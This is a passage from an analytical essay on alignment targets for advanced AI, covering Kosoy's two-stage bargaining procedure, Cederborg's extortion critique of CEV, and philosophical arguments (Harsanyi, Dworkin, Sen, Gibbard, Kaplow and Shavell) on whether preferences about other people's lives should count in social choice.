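Kosoy chose everyone's death as the disagreement point because she expected that, if bargaining failed and there was no aligned AI, people would eventually build an unaligned one that killed them all. This choice also gives every user a veto, and some might use it. If even one user would rather have everyone die than accept any available agreement, no agreement can make that user better off than the disagreement point. In an early version of the proposal, Kosoy thought the AI might have to filter out such people. Denosing reduces the need for this because it removes a wish for other users to die, but it doesn't remove a wish that no further people should ever exist.

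In a footnote she suggested a different disagreement point, in which the AI maximises the utility of one randomly chosen user. A person who wants everyone dead would then have one chance in $n$ of getting their way, but could no longer block an agreement outright. Ordinary people would also have a better fallback than death. In the resource example, spiteful Ann gets about 59% in direct bargaining with this disagreement point, down from 72%, because Ben now has an even chance of taking everything if they fail to agree.

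The disadvantage is that people who want to harm others also have a chance of being chosen. Even a small chance can give them a great deal of power.

### Cederborg's argument about punishment

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for what a very advanced AI should do. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would act on the wishes that most existing people would share if they knew everything it knew, had considered all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. Where people would still disagree, one version uses a kind of parliament, in which delegates representing one person each negotiate and vote on what the AI should do.

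The delegates have to negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, although the AI doesn't hold one. This pretence is meant to stop a narrow majority from imposing its will, since even a small minority would have some chance of winning. But it also makes a random dictator the disagreement point.

Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) explains how this can go wrong. Suppose a tiny number of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and sincerely want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. If there is no deal, the fanatics' delegates vote for the maximum punishment, and the heretics' delegates must treat this as a real risk. They will accept the certainty of a lesser punishment if they prefer it to a small chance of the maximum one, and the fanatics will accept it too. The lesser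 punishment can be almost arbitrarily bad, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates $10^{15}$ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic will care about them as much as possible, and torments these minds for $10^{15}$ subjective years.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to the Arbital entry in 2023, and he gave a simpler version. Suppose 1% of people want to create hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, a lottery over dictators gives everyone else

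$$0.99\times1+0.01\times(-100)=-0.01.$$

The 1% can therefore demand all the resources in exchange for doing no harm, and the other 99% are slightly better off accepting. The threat needn't be a bluff, since the argument assumes the 1% really want hell for the others. Yudkowsky concluded that negotiations shouldn't start from a random dictator.

### Whether stage one answers it

With everyone's death as the disagreement point, fanatics can no longer threaten anything worse than death. Under direct bargaining this isn't much protection, as X's case showed. Stage one adds protection by evaluating the fanatics' utilities as if the other users were already suffering exactly as the fanatics wish. The fanatics then gain nothing more from actual punishment, so they have no reason to ask for it. Stage two uses their original utilities, so they want punishment again, but the heretics can refuse and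 keep the first agreement. This is a good answer to Cederborg for punishments that existing users would experience themselves.

It is much less secure if we start from a random user's ideal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben gets their way when they fail to agree. Ben would take the whole unit, which is worth 1 to him. Ann would take the whole unit and also have Ben tortured, which is worth −21 to him. Ben's disagreement value is therefore $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times(-21)=-10$. Leaving out the constant, Ann's corrected disagreement value is ½, since she has an even chance of getting everything. Stage one maximises

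$$\left(\sqrt{x_A}-\tfrac12\right)\left(\sqrt{x_B}+10\right)$$

and gives Ann more than 99%. Nobody tortures Ben, because this would add nothing to Ann's corrected utility, but the threat has cost him almost all his resources. This is the extortion that Yudkowsky described, and denosing hasn't prevented it. We could have the randomly chosen user maximise their corrected utility instead. But a corrected Ann doesn't care whether the AI tortures Ben, so the AI would also need a rule for breaking ties in his favour.

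New minds cause trouble even if the starting point is death. Cederborg raised this problem in a discussion of *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, a plan to give every person a separate utopia and an AI advocate to represent them. In his example, Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone, but it matters to him that an ethical AI built his utopia, and he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics such as Steve. The plan's rules forbid torture and require newly created minds to consent to their creation. So Bob's advocate creates OldSteve, a version of Steve who thinks he has a duty to exist and who suffers horribly because of how his own mind works. Steve considers OldSteve to be himself in a relevant sense and would be horrified, but he never finds out. (A defender of the plan replied that Bob's advocate shouldn't be allowed to know that Steve exists.)

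OldSteve isn't a user, because he didn't exist when the AI was launched. His suffering belongs to $y$, so stage one doesn't remove Bob's wish for it. The same applies to the tormented minds in Cederborg's first example.

Steve has some protection, because his corrected utility includes his wish that OldSteve not suffer, and that wish counts even if he never learns what happened. But there may be many Bobs. If a million of them each gain as little from OldSteve's suffering as X's enemies gained from X's, and the suffering is as bad for Steve as the punishment was for X, the earlier calculation applies. Nash's rule leaves Steve with a tenth of his gain over death, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule leaves him with nearly all of it. So Kosoy's original reason for preferring Kalai-Smorodinsky still matters for preferences that the operator doesn't remove. Stage two also starts from the first agreement,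 so Steve would have to compensate the Bobs to stop OldSteve's suffering.

Bob's wish could also prevent an agreement. The wish is about how the AI behaves, which is again part of $y$ unless a user experiences it. If Bob would rather have everyone die than live under an AI that neglects its duty to punish, and Steve would rather die than accept the punishment, there is no agreement that both prefer to death. Kosoy's stronger correction would remove Bob's wish, but she would have to decide that he should receive it.

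Cederborg prefers to restrict which preferences the AI adopts. Under the rule in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, the AI ignores a preference about Steve unless it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of the AI taking it into account. The same goes for everyone else. He argues that it is safer not to give an AI the aim of hurting Steve than to rely on rules about what it may do, because a clever AI with that aim can find loopholes that no human would think of.

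This rule would keep Ann's wish that Ben be fed, whereas Kosoy's procedure removes it at first and has to recover it in stage two. But the AI would have to judge which preferences count as concern for someone's well-being, which the operator doesn't require. Ann, for example, might sincerely believe that churchgoing is good for Ben. The rule also depends on what a preference is about. Steve could veto the creation of OldSteve only if the AI accepted Steve's view that a preference about OldSteve is a preference about Steve.

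## Arguments for and against discounting preferences about others

Kosoy's operator and Cederborg's rule differ over whether to exclude kind preferences. To choose between them, or to reject both, we need a reason why a preference about another person's life should count for less than a preference about one's own. Philosophers and economists have offered several reasons, which apply to different preferences.

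### Tax and torture

Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, a law review article, retells an example of Sen's. Ann is poor and Ben is rich. The government could tax Ben and give the money to Ann. Or it could leave his money alone and let Ann, who is a sadist, torture him. Sen supposes that Ann would be exactly as well satisfied either way, and so would Ben. With some numbers added, the case looks like this:

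| | Ann | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Tax | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Torture | 8 | 7 | 15 |

Someone who judges outcomes by utility levels alone has to call the tax and the torture equally good, and a utilitarian has to prefer the torture to doing nothing. Sen took this as a reason to reject *welfarism*, the view that only individual utilities matter in judging an outcome.

The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by calling such cases unrealistic. He thought that real sadists don't gain nearly as much as their victims lose, and that our moral intuitions developed for ordinary cases. But small gains can add up to outweigh the victims' losses if the group is large enough, as they did for Dai's bloc, whose members gained only 0.01 each. Chang adds that this can matter in ordinary cases too. If the arguments for and against an immigration restriction are nearly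 balanced, xenophobic preferences could decide whether it is adopted.

The size of the bloc also matters if these preferences are discounted rather than ignored. If the bloc's wish to punish X counts at a tenth of its strength, the 1,000 members gain 1 in total, which is less than X's loss of 5, so X is not punished. With more than 5,000 members, the total gain exceeds X's loss and the punishment goes ahead again. Chang concludes that a liberal theory must give such preferences no weight. A planner with a fixed population could instead use a large enough discount, but would first have to know how many people want to hurt X and how strongly.

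### Goodwill towards a sadist

Harsanyi was a utilitarian, but he wanted to exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his essay "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour", which Chang quotes, he argued that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards Ann can oblige us to help her get what she wants, but it cannot oblige us to help her hurt Ben out of malice. Harsanyi would still count Ann as a member of the moral community, but would exclude the hostile part of her personality.

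This is plausible as a claim about whom we should help, but it is less clear that it tells us which preferences to count. If Ann is a friend, we can refuse to help her hurt Ben and still be sorry that she is frustrated. Someone with goodwill towards both of them might give her satisfaction its ordinary weight and conclude that Ben's suffering outweighs it. J. J. C. Smart similarly held that no pleasure is bad in itself and that sadism repels us because sadists do harm.

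We can separate Ann's pleasure at Ben's supposed misfortune from any harm to Ben. Suppose a false rumour that Ben has lost his job makes Ann happy for a day, and Ben never hears of it. Goodwill towards Ann seems, if anything, to be a reason to be glad that she was happy.

The exclusion also fits badly with other things Harsanyi wrote. Heath (1988) quotes his rule that a sympathetic observer must judge consequences by the wants and preferences of the people affected, which would include the sadist's. And Harsanyi had earlier derived utilitarianism from what a self-interested person would choose without knowing who they were going to be. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,001 people in Dai's example would expect to gain

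$$\frac{1000\times0.01-5}{1001}\approx0.005$$

from the punishment, and so would vote for it. Eric Rakowski objected on these lines that a utilitarian who excludes preferences about others has abandoned the idea behind utilitarianism. Chang answers that we can start from a different idea, an observer with equal concern for everyone. That rescues the exclusion, but the equal concern now does the work that Harsanyi gave to goodwill.

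Even if we accept Harsanyi's argument, it covers only some nosy preferences. Ann may want Ben in church every Sunday without any ill will, because she is fond of him and fears for his soul. Envy is also harder to classify than sadism. A tenant who resents his landlord's wealth may be envious or may think the rent unjust, and his utility function could be the same in both cases. Harsanyi deliberately counted people's extra concern for their families and friends, though he later agreed with Dworkin that it should be excluded too.

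### Equal concern

Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, wanted to exclude much more than malice. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished *personal preferences*, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from *external preferences*, about how these go to other people. His example is a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may favour the policy out of a personal preference for improving his own chances, or out of an external preference based on contempt for black people. External preferences needn't be hostile. A man who wishes black students well but takes more pleasure in white students' success also has one.

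Suppose one place is left, worth 5 to a black applicant and 5 to a white one, so their personal preferences balance. If 100 other people would each lose 0.1 from seeing the black applicant admitted, their total loss of 10 means the white applicant gets the place, though none of the 100 wanted it themselves. Dworkin objected that the black applicant's chances then depend on how much respect or affection other people have for him, as well as on who else needs the place. He thought this was incompatible with treating the applicant as an equal, and called it a form of double counting.

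The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving external preferences out is *under*counting. A planner who ignores what the 100 want for others shows them less concern than he shows people whose wishes are about themselves. C. Edwin Baker called the omission half counting. The critics are right about the arithmetic, since each of the 100 has one utility function and the sum includes it once. Dworkin later explained that he had meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

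Hart and Dworkin disagree about whether equality applies to people's wishes or to their lives. Hart is right if it applies to wishes, but Dworkin has a good case if it applies to lives, because the applicant loses a career to satisfy people whose own lives would be the same either way. The phrase "equal concern" fits both readings, so it can't settle which is correct. Chang accepts Dworkin's conclusion but thinks the charge of double counting assumes what Dworkin needed to prove.

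Dworkin had another argument, about a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews to have fewer. Utilitarianism gives everyone's preferences equal weight, so a utilitarian has to believe that the Nazi's theory is false. Dworkin thought it inconsistent to believe this and then treat the Nazi's preference like any other. Chang finds no contradiction, because a utilitarian can argue against the Nazi's theory and still count his disappointment.

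But Brian Barry, a political philosopher, thought it eccentric for someone judging what is best for society to base that judgment partly on other people's answers to the same question. Ann's view that Ben's practice is wrong is her answer to the question the planner is asking. If she is right, the planner has a reason to ban the practice whether or not she minds it, and if she is wrong, it is hard to see why Ben should suffer for her mistake.

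The argument from the Nazi applies to moral and political convictions of every kind, including non-utilitarian egalitarian theories, but not to favouritism that rests on no theory. Someone who simply likes to see people from his own village get the jobs isn't making a claim about justice. Chang would exclude this preference too, because it is partial between other people, but that reason relies again on equal concern.

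### Moral views about one's own life

Dworkin also excluded preferences about one's own consumption that depend on external preferences, such as an ascetic's wish to have less so that other people can have more. Chang objects that a planner following this rule would have a reason to make the ascetic consume more. The planner would also treat the hours that environmentalists spend recycling out of conviction as a burden with no benefit to them, and try to reduce those hours.

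He would fix this by letting people apply their moral views to their own lives but not to anyone else's. If Ann morally objects to pornography, her wish not to come across it in the street counts, but her wish that Ben not look at it at home doesn't.

Kosoy's operator makes a similar distinction but can treat the ascetic as harshly as Dworkin did. In the earlier example, Ann cared about Ben's share of the loaf as much as her own, but after the correction she apparently wanted all of it. The recyclers may fare better, because any concern they have for a forest that nobody visits belongs to $y$, which ordinary denosing does not change.

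Chang also points out that Dworkin never defined a "good". If Ann's satisfaction at Ben's churchgoing were a good, her wish for it would be a personal preference, and the distinction between personal and external preferences would disappear. Chang suggests that Dworkin may have meant only the preference holder's own sensory or physical experiences, which is close to what Kosoy calls an experience history.

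### Laundering preferences

*Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 1995) starts from a contrast like Sen's, between feeding a starving person and indulging his sadism. The usual remedy is to give people rights that protect them from meddlesome preferences, regardless of the sum of utilities. Goodin considers turning to rights premature, because a planner could try to clean up the preferences before adding them.

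His justification, as Chang reports it, comes from the logic of collective choice. If we have decided to make social decisions by combining people's preferences, that decision limits which preferences we can count. The clearest case is someone's preference that we ignore Ben's preferences, since satisfying it would undo the procedure by which we counted it.

Goodin's justification does not easily support excluding every preference about other people. Ann's wish that Ben go to church, for example, does not lower his standing in the procedure. Baker proposed excluding only preferences that deny people's equal worth, which seems to be about as much as Goodin's justification supports. Larry Alexander, another legal scholar, gives examples of preferences that Baker's proposal would still count. People can believe that heterosexuality is the only moral form of sexuality, or that some roles are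 immoral for women and others for men, without thinking that anyone is worth less.

Goodin also thinks that sadistic preferences lead people to appeal to rights only because theorists describe preferences as rankings of outcomes and leave out the reasons behind them. A planner who knew the reasons could tell whether Ann wants Ben in church out of love or contempt. Kosoy's operator treats both motives alike. An AI that looked into people's reasons could be more selective about which preferences to discount, but its users would have a motive to present contempt as concern.

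### Counting every preference

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, argued that we should judge legal policies only by their effects on people's well-being, with no separate weight for fairness. They define well-being to include everything a person values. Their follow-up essay, also titled *Fairness Versus Welfare* (2003), gives as examples aesthetic fulfilment, feelings for other people, and the satisfaction of knowing that vicious criminals get what they deserve. They use this broad definition because, they argue, welfare matters morally only because it consists of what matters to individuals, and analysts should not decide what other people ought to value.

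One objection to Dworkin concerns an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the money alone but enjoys pleasing her audience. If that pleasure doesn't count, the objection goes, she shouldn't be allowed to perform. This objection is weaker against denosing, because the operator keeps the enjoyment that the singer experiences herself and removes only a wish for her listeners to be pleased in ways she never notices.

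Kaplow and Shavell's best-known argument is that any principle that gives weight to something besides well-being will sometimes make everyone worse off. They ask who is treated fairly in such a case. The argument is easiest to see with people in identical positions. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a private practice that raises their own well-being by 4, but the other person disapproves of it and loses 6 as a result. Banning both practices would leave each of them better off by 2. A planner who ignores disapproval would allow both practices, even though Ann and Ben would each prefer the ban.

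Sen's example gives the same result without identical positions. A planner who ignores Ann's sadistic pleasure counts her utility under torture as 4 instead of 8, so the torture totals 11 and the tax 15. If the torture also came with a small benefit that raised both people's utility by 0.1, Ann and Ben would both prefer this package to the tax. The planner's total would be only 11.2 for the package, against 15 for the tax, so choosing the tax would override Ben, the victim, as well as Ann.

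Chang's answer is to give unanimity priority, and to ignore objectionable preferences only when people disagree. Kaplow and Shavell reply that such hybrids go round in circles. To see how, add a heavier tax that leaves Ann with 9 and Ben with 5:

- Ann prefers the heavier tax to the ordinary one and Ben doesn't, so the planner compares corrected totals and picks the ordinary tax, by 15 to 14.
- Ann also prefers the heavier tax to the torture package and Ben doesn't. The planner picks the heavier tax, by 14 to 11.2.
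- Ann and Ben both prefer the torture package to the ordinary tax, so the planner picks the torture package.

Every option loses to one of the others. Chang says the social welfare functions he proposes rank all options without cycles, but they violate some conditions that social choice theorists sometimes impose.

Kosoy's procedure avoids the circle because it doesn't compare options in pairs. A simplified version chooses the option with the highest corrected total and then moves to any option everyone prefers. With all three options available, it starts at the ordinary tax and ends at the torture package. Without the ordinary tax, it starts at the heavier tax and stays there. So the choice between the heavier tax and the torture package depends on whether a third option is available, even though nobody ends up with that option. Nash's axioms rule out this dependence for a single round of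 bargaining.

How much the Pareto argument proves about nosy preferences depends on what "worse off" means. Kaplow and Shavell themselves allow that someone with a narrower view of well-being could apply their main arguments to well-being in that sense. Dworkin could then say that the 100 people who resent the black applicant are no worse off when the school admits him. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Welfare Economics, Morality and the Law*, writes that welfare economics cannot leave out enjoyment of other people's unhappiness, but this follows from its assumption that social welfare depends only on subjective utility. It gives no independent reason to accept the assumption. (In a book of 1987, Shavell had suggested that the pleasure of battering someone might not count towards social welfare.)

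*Should we all be welfare economists?*, a reply to Kaplow and Shavell by one of their colleagues, argues that people don't always value their own well-being most. Someone who gives up a comfortable life for a cause may be doing what she most prefers and still be worse off. Kornhauser (2003), in *Preference, Well-Being, and Morality in Social Decisions*, likewise criticises Kaplow and Shavell for counting every concern a person has, including duty and justice, as a preference. If what people prefer can differ from what is good for them, a unanimous wish for a ban doesn't show that the ban makes anyone better off. Their consent might still be a good reason to respect the wish.

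Kaplow and Shavell also expect objectionable preferences to cause little trouble in practice. They argue that other people will usually lose more than a sadist gains, and that policies that go against hostile preferences may change those preferences over time. Chang replies that genocide would be no more acceptable if the majority's hatred were impossible to change.

### Driving to work

Graham (2000), in *Are All Preferences Nosy?*, attacks the distinction that all these exclusions rely on. He argues that when we assess an action, we should consider what had to happen to make it possible as well as what it leads to. He extends this to preferences through a discussion of Barry and Dworkin. In his view, rights and intentions alone can't explain what is wrong with nosy preferences, so we also have to appeal to the consequences of acting on them. If so, every other preference shares some of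 the features that make nosy preferences objectionable.

Ann's preference for driving to work affects other people, even though it seems to be only about her own life. For her to drive, other people had to extract the oil and build the road, perhaps through someone's garden. When she drives, she puts exhaust into the air that Ben breathes, delays him at the junction and slightly raises his risk of an accident. All this may be worse for him than shaving off his beard. If so, and if nosy preferences are objectionable because of the burdens they place on other people, Ann's wish to drive is more objectionable than a wish for Ben to be clean-shaven.

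The two preferences still differ in what Ann wants. She would be just as happy if the same drive had no effect on Ben, but only a change in Ben can satisfy her wish about the beard. The operator therefore keeps the value of the drive in Ann's utility. It also keeps the exhaust and the delay in Ben's utility, since he experiences them himself, so the planner can weigh them against the drive. Chang makes a similar reply to Kaplow and Shavell, who point out that almost any taste affects third parties. A liking for music, for example, gives an advantage to people born with musical talent, but Chang regards this as incidental to what the music lover wants.

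Graham's claim holds against anyone who objects to nosy preferences only because satisfying them does harm. Dworkin objected instead that the applicant's chances fell because of what other people thought of him. Graham would reply that this isn't enough without consequences, and he has a point, since nobody would bother to exclude a wish about Ben that could never harm him. But harm can be necessary to the complaint without being all of it. The complaint may also require that the harm come from what other people think of Ben, which isn't true of a drive that harms him equally.

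The content of a preference can be hard to determine. If Ann wants to drive the most expensive car in the street, her satisfaction depends on what Ben drives, so her preference for driving is partly nosy.

### How much each argument removes

The arguments give different answers about preferences that people commonly have:

| What Ann wants | Harsanyi's goodwill | Dworkin's equal concern | Kaplow and Shavell | Denosing |
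|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben to suffer | removes | removes | keep | removes |
| Ben to go to church, for his own good | keeps | removes | keep | removes |
| Ben to have a meal | keeps | removes | keep | removes |
| An unvisited forest to survive | keeps | unclear | keep | keeps |

Harsanyi's argument supports excluding little besides malice, and a planner who followed it would have to know people's motives. Only something like Dworkin's argument supports an exclusion as broad as Kosoy's first stage. Kosoy started from the practical problem of protecting X, and removing malice would have been enough for that if an AI could reliably recognise it. The breadth of her operator is easier to defend as a way to avoid having to identify malice than as a view about which preferences deserve to count.

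Someone who agrees with Kaplow and Shavell and excludes no preferences can still protect Ben's privacy. Crooked Timber's *Other-regarding preferences* (2003), a blog post, finds the right approach in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill argued that we are all better off if society marks out a sphere of self-regarding actions and lets people choose for themselves within it. He did not try to prove from first principles that preferences about others don't count. Ann's disapproval counts fully when society sets the boundary, but she can't use it afterwards to overrule Ben inside his own sphere. The boundary can change over time. The post guesses that most of its readers would permit openly gay behaviour, limit public nudity and prohibit smoking in enclosed public places, and adds that people would have answered differently fifty years earlier.

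## Letting each person decide about their own life

Mill's private sphere can become a rule for social choice. When two outcomes differ only in Ben's own life, society should rank them as Ben does. Nobody has to decide which of Ann's preferences are nosy, because none of her preferences between such outcomes count. But Sen showed that even a very weak version of this rule conflicts with the Pareto principle.

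### The prude and the lewd reader

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from a common complaint that majority voting is illiberal. On this view, if you would like pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer them white. Sen required much less, only that at least two people each get their way over at least one pair of outcomes.

His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, a prude and a lewd reader. The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd reader have it. The lewd reader would enjoy reading the book, but would get more enjoyment from the thought of the prude having to read it. A passage in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) describes the lewd reader as keener to corrupt the prude than to enjoy his own corruption.

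| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reader reads |
| Lewd reader | Prude reads | Lewd reader reads | Nobody reads |

If the choice is between the prude reading and nobody reading, only the prude's own reading is at stake. He doesn't want to read, so society prefers that nobody does. If the choice is between the lewd reader reading and nobody reading, it is the lewd reader's business, and society prefers that he reads. That leaves the choice between the two readers. Both men would rather the prude read, so by the Pareto principle society prefers that too. Putting the three together gives

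$$\text{prude reads}\succ\text{lewd reader reads}\succ\text{nobody reads}\succ\text{prude reads}.$$

Sen proved that any rule that respects both the Pareto principle and two people's rights will produce cycles for some combinations of preferences, so that whichever outcome society picks, it ranks another one higher. The result doesn't depend on comparing utilities between people, so a better common unit wouldn't help. Sen concluded that someone with liberal values may have to give up the Pareto principle.

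In a larger society, the cycle arises only if everyone else also prefers that the prude read or, under the strong Pareto principle, at least doesn't mind. But it is fairly common for two neighbours to have a quarrel that nobody else cares about.

### Leaving some preferences out

One response is that the two men have the wrong sort of preferences for the Pareto principle to apply. In 1975 the social choice theorist Julian Blau proposed a test for this that uses only rankings. If someone prefers $a$ to $b$ and ranks both $c$ and $d$ between them, their preference between $a$ and $b$ is stronger than their preference between $c$ and $d$. The same holds if the two pairs share one endpoint. A person is *meddlesome* if they oppose someone else's private choice more strongly, in this sense, than they care about their own.

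The prude goes from his best outcome to his worst if the lewd reader reads the book, but only to his middle one if he has to read it himself. He is therefore meddlesome, and so is the lewd reader. The cycle can't arise unless both are. The prude prefers nobody reading the book to reading it himself, and the Pareto step requires him to prefer reading it himself to the lewd reader reading it. The only ranking that fits both preferences is meddlesome. The same argument applies to the lewd reader. With two people, then, a planner could respect both rights and the Pareto principle whenever at least one person isn't meddlesome.

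The same rankings can also make the prude look like a victim. Saari and Petron (2019) interpret Sen's cycles as signs that one person's choice imposes difficulties on others, and one of their solutions lets a person decide only if the choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities". This condition is sensible for playing the trumpet at night, but the prude suffers only from disapproval. If disapproval counts as a strong externality, people can lose a right merely because someone else minds them using it.

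Sen suggested a different answer in 1976. He distinguished the preferences people have from the ones they want society to count. Under his *conditional* Pareto principle, society must follow a unanimous preference only if everyone wants that preference to count. The prude, for example, may hate the idea of the lewd reader having the book but not want that preference to count, because he thinks what the other man reads is none of his business.

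The economist Kotaro Suzumura developed this idea in 1978. Craven (1982), in *Liberalism and Individual Preferences*, explains that Suzumura's "liberal individual" asks society to count only those of his preferences that are compatible with other people's preferences over their own protected choices. A liberal prude wouldn't ask society to count his preference for nobody reading the book over the lewd reader reading it. He also couldn't consistently ask it to count his preference for reading the book himself over the lewd reader reading it. He prefers nobody reading it to reading it himself, so the two preferences together would imply the one he has withdrawn. Without his preference for reading the book himself over the lewd reader reading it, the Pareto step fails, and society can let the lewd reader read.

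One liberal individual is enough to keep the preferences society has to follow from forming a cycle, however many others meddle. The preferences that this person wants counted and everybody's preferences over their own protected choices fit into a single ranking without cycles. Society has to follow a preference only if it comes from someone's right, or if it is unanimous and the liberal individual wants it counted, so every preference it has to follow belongs to that ranking. Suzumura's extension covers richer systems of rights, provided that the rights don't conflict with each other.

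The liberal individual can be a bystander, which is a little odd. Suppose a third person, Carl, also prefers that the prude read, but doesn't ask society to count this preference because it conflicts with the two men's rights. By withholding it, he prevents a trade that both men want. It would be strange if they could trade if Carl were a busybody but not if he were considerate.

Craven goes further and treats liberalism as a feature of people's preferences rather than building rights into the decision rule. If Ann is liberal towards Ben about which book he reads, she prefers that he read whichever he prefers. Deferring in this way removes some disagreements. With three people, three options and every combination of rankings equally likely, there is no majority winner in 1 case in 18. The figure falls to 1 in 27 in an example where two of the three people each defer to another over one pair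 of options.

Craven also proves that people can defer to each other in this way without contradiction, as long as each person's own commitments are coherent. Contradictions can arise if some people disagree with others on principle. For example, if Ann always wants what Ben wants for himself, and Ben always wants the opposite of what Ann wants, no pair of preferences fits both commitments.

On his account, Ben's rights last only as long as enough people are willing to respect them. This is realistic about politics, but it is little help to X, because almost everyone wants to hurt him. Kosoy's operator corrects the preferences of a hostile bloc even if none of its members sees anything wrong with them.

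### Rights that people can give up

In 1974, the philosopher Allan Gibbard instead left everyone's preferences as they were and let people waive their rights when insisting on them would backfire.

The prude has a right not to read the book. If he uses it, nobody reads, but the lewd reader can then use his own right to read it. The prude likes that outcome less than reading the book himself, so he waives his right. The lewd reader has no similar reason to waive his. Society is left preferring the prude reading to the lewd reader reading, and the lewd reader reading to nobody reading. These preferences don't form a cycle, and the prude reads.

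The lewd reader therefore gets the book under liberal preferences, while the prude gets it under waivable rights. The results differ because Gibbard lets each man bargain with his own freedom, whereas a person who respects other people's rights has no interest in bargaining for them.

Gibbard also found that rights can conflict even without the Pareto principle. Suppose Ann wants to live where Ben lives, and Ben wants to live where Ann doesn't. If both are in the city, Ben would rather be in the country. If he moves there, Ann would rather be there too. Ben would then prefer the city, and Ann would want to follow him back. Each comparison changes only one person's home. If society defers to that person every time, its preferences form a cycle.

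### Two copies and two stages

The two answers correspond closely to the two stages of Kosoy's procedure. To see this, suppose each man has a copy, so both can read if they like. The prude loses 1 if he reads and 2 if the lewd reader does. The lewd reader gains 1 if he reads and 2 if the prude does.

| Who reads | Prude | Lewd reader | Prude, corrected | Lewd reader, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
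| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Only the prude | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Only the lewd reader | −2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | −3 | 3 | −1 | 3 |

In stage one, both men get their highest corrected utility when only the lewd reader reads, so they have nothing to bargain over. Stage two returns to their original utilities, which are −2 and 1 for that outcome but −1 and 2 if only the prude reads. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both select the outcome in which only the prude reads, even if lotteries are available. Stage one therefore gives the result of liberal preferences, and stage two changes it to Gibbard's.

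The correction still matters, because it determines what happens if one of them won't trade. Suppose the lewd reader enjoys the book but doesn't care what the prude reads, and each man's life is otherwise worth 10 more than death. Under direct bargaining from death, the Nash product is 10 × 10 = 100 if nobody reads and 8 × 11 = 88 if the lewd reader does, so he loses the book because the prude disapproves. In the two-stage procedure he keeps it, because the prude has nothing to offer him in exchange. If he did care what the prude reads, he would give up the book in a trade he preferred.

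Blau's test nearly picks out the cases in which stage two changes the result. Measure everything in units of each man's stake in his own reading, and let $c$ be how much the prude cares about the lewd reader's reading and $k$ how much the lewd reader cares about the prude's. A straight swap benefits both only if $c$ and $k$ are both greater than 1, which makes both men meddlesome. With lotteries, it is enough that

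$$ck>1.$$

For example, let $c=3$ and $k=\tfrac12$, so that only the prude meddles. The prude could agree to read for certain if the lewd reader's chance of reading falls from 100% to 60%. The prude then loses 1 and gains 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the lewd reader loses 0.4 and gains 0.5, so both are better off. When people can trade in probabilities, a strong enough preference on one side can make up for a weak one on the other.

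### Should a liberal accept the trade?

The case for accepting the trade is that both men want it, nobody else is affected, and either could refuse. People often give up some freedom in their own homes in exchange for something they want from someone else, as when a smoker agrees to stop if his wife gives up her motorcycle. Forbidding the prude and the lewd reader to trade would interfere in a private matter between two people, which liberals are supposed to oppose.

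One reason to hesitate over the trade is that it makes each man's own life worse. The prude reads a book he hates, and the lewd reader goes without one he would love. Each gains only from what happens to the other. This matters to someone who thinks, like Dworkin, that preferences about other people should never count. But a liberal can reject that view and consistently hold that the prude's disapproval gives him no claim on the lewd reader, while the prude may still give up his own comfort because of it.

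The trade is also hard to enforce. The lewd reader would do better by reading his copy as well, and the prude would do better by only pretending to read his. If both cheat, they are back where they started. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse than if neither had cheated. To prevent cheating, someone would have to watch both men in private. Sen raised this problem in his later defences of the theorem. A liberal could allow the agreement and still refuse to have anyone check that the men keep it.

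In Kosoy's procedure, the AI carries out the result, so the trade needs no separate enforcement, but nobody agrees to it either. The AI works out that both men would score higher if the prude read the book, and treats this as consent. The lewd reader might prefer that outcome and still refuse to propose it, because he thinks that what other people read is their own business. His utility function leaves out this scruple unless it covers how outcomes come about as well as the outcomes themselves. A liberal has good reason to accept a trade that people make themselves and can later back out of, but much less reason to accept a permanent one that an AI has inferred from their preferences.

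### Individual sovereignty

Sen's condition lets each of two people decide between a single pair of outcomes. In *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, the economist Mori (2026) asks what follows if everyone decides about the whole of their own life, including its risks. An outcome here is a list with one entry for each person, as in the first section but without the remainder $r$. Everyone has a utility function over complete lists, and so does society.

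Society respects *individual sovereignty* if it agrees with Ann about any two gambles that differ only in her own prospects, meaning that they give everyone else the same joint distribution of outcomes. The condition covers attitudes to risk as well as tastes. For example, Ann and society both prefer that she not be injured in a car accident, but if she would rather take the small risk than wear a seatbelt, a society that requires her to wear one violates her sovereignty.

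Mori also needs an assumption about individuals, which he calls *mutual independence*. Ann may care about her own outcome and about other people's, but not about how the two are correlated. Suppose one coin toss decides whether Ann and Ben both do well or both do badly, and another decides which of them does well while the other does badly. Under either toss, each person has an even chance of doing well, so Ann must be indifferent between the two.

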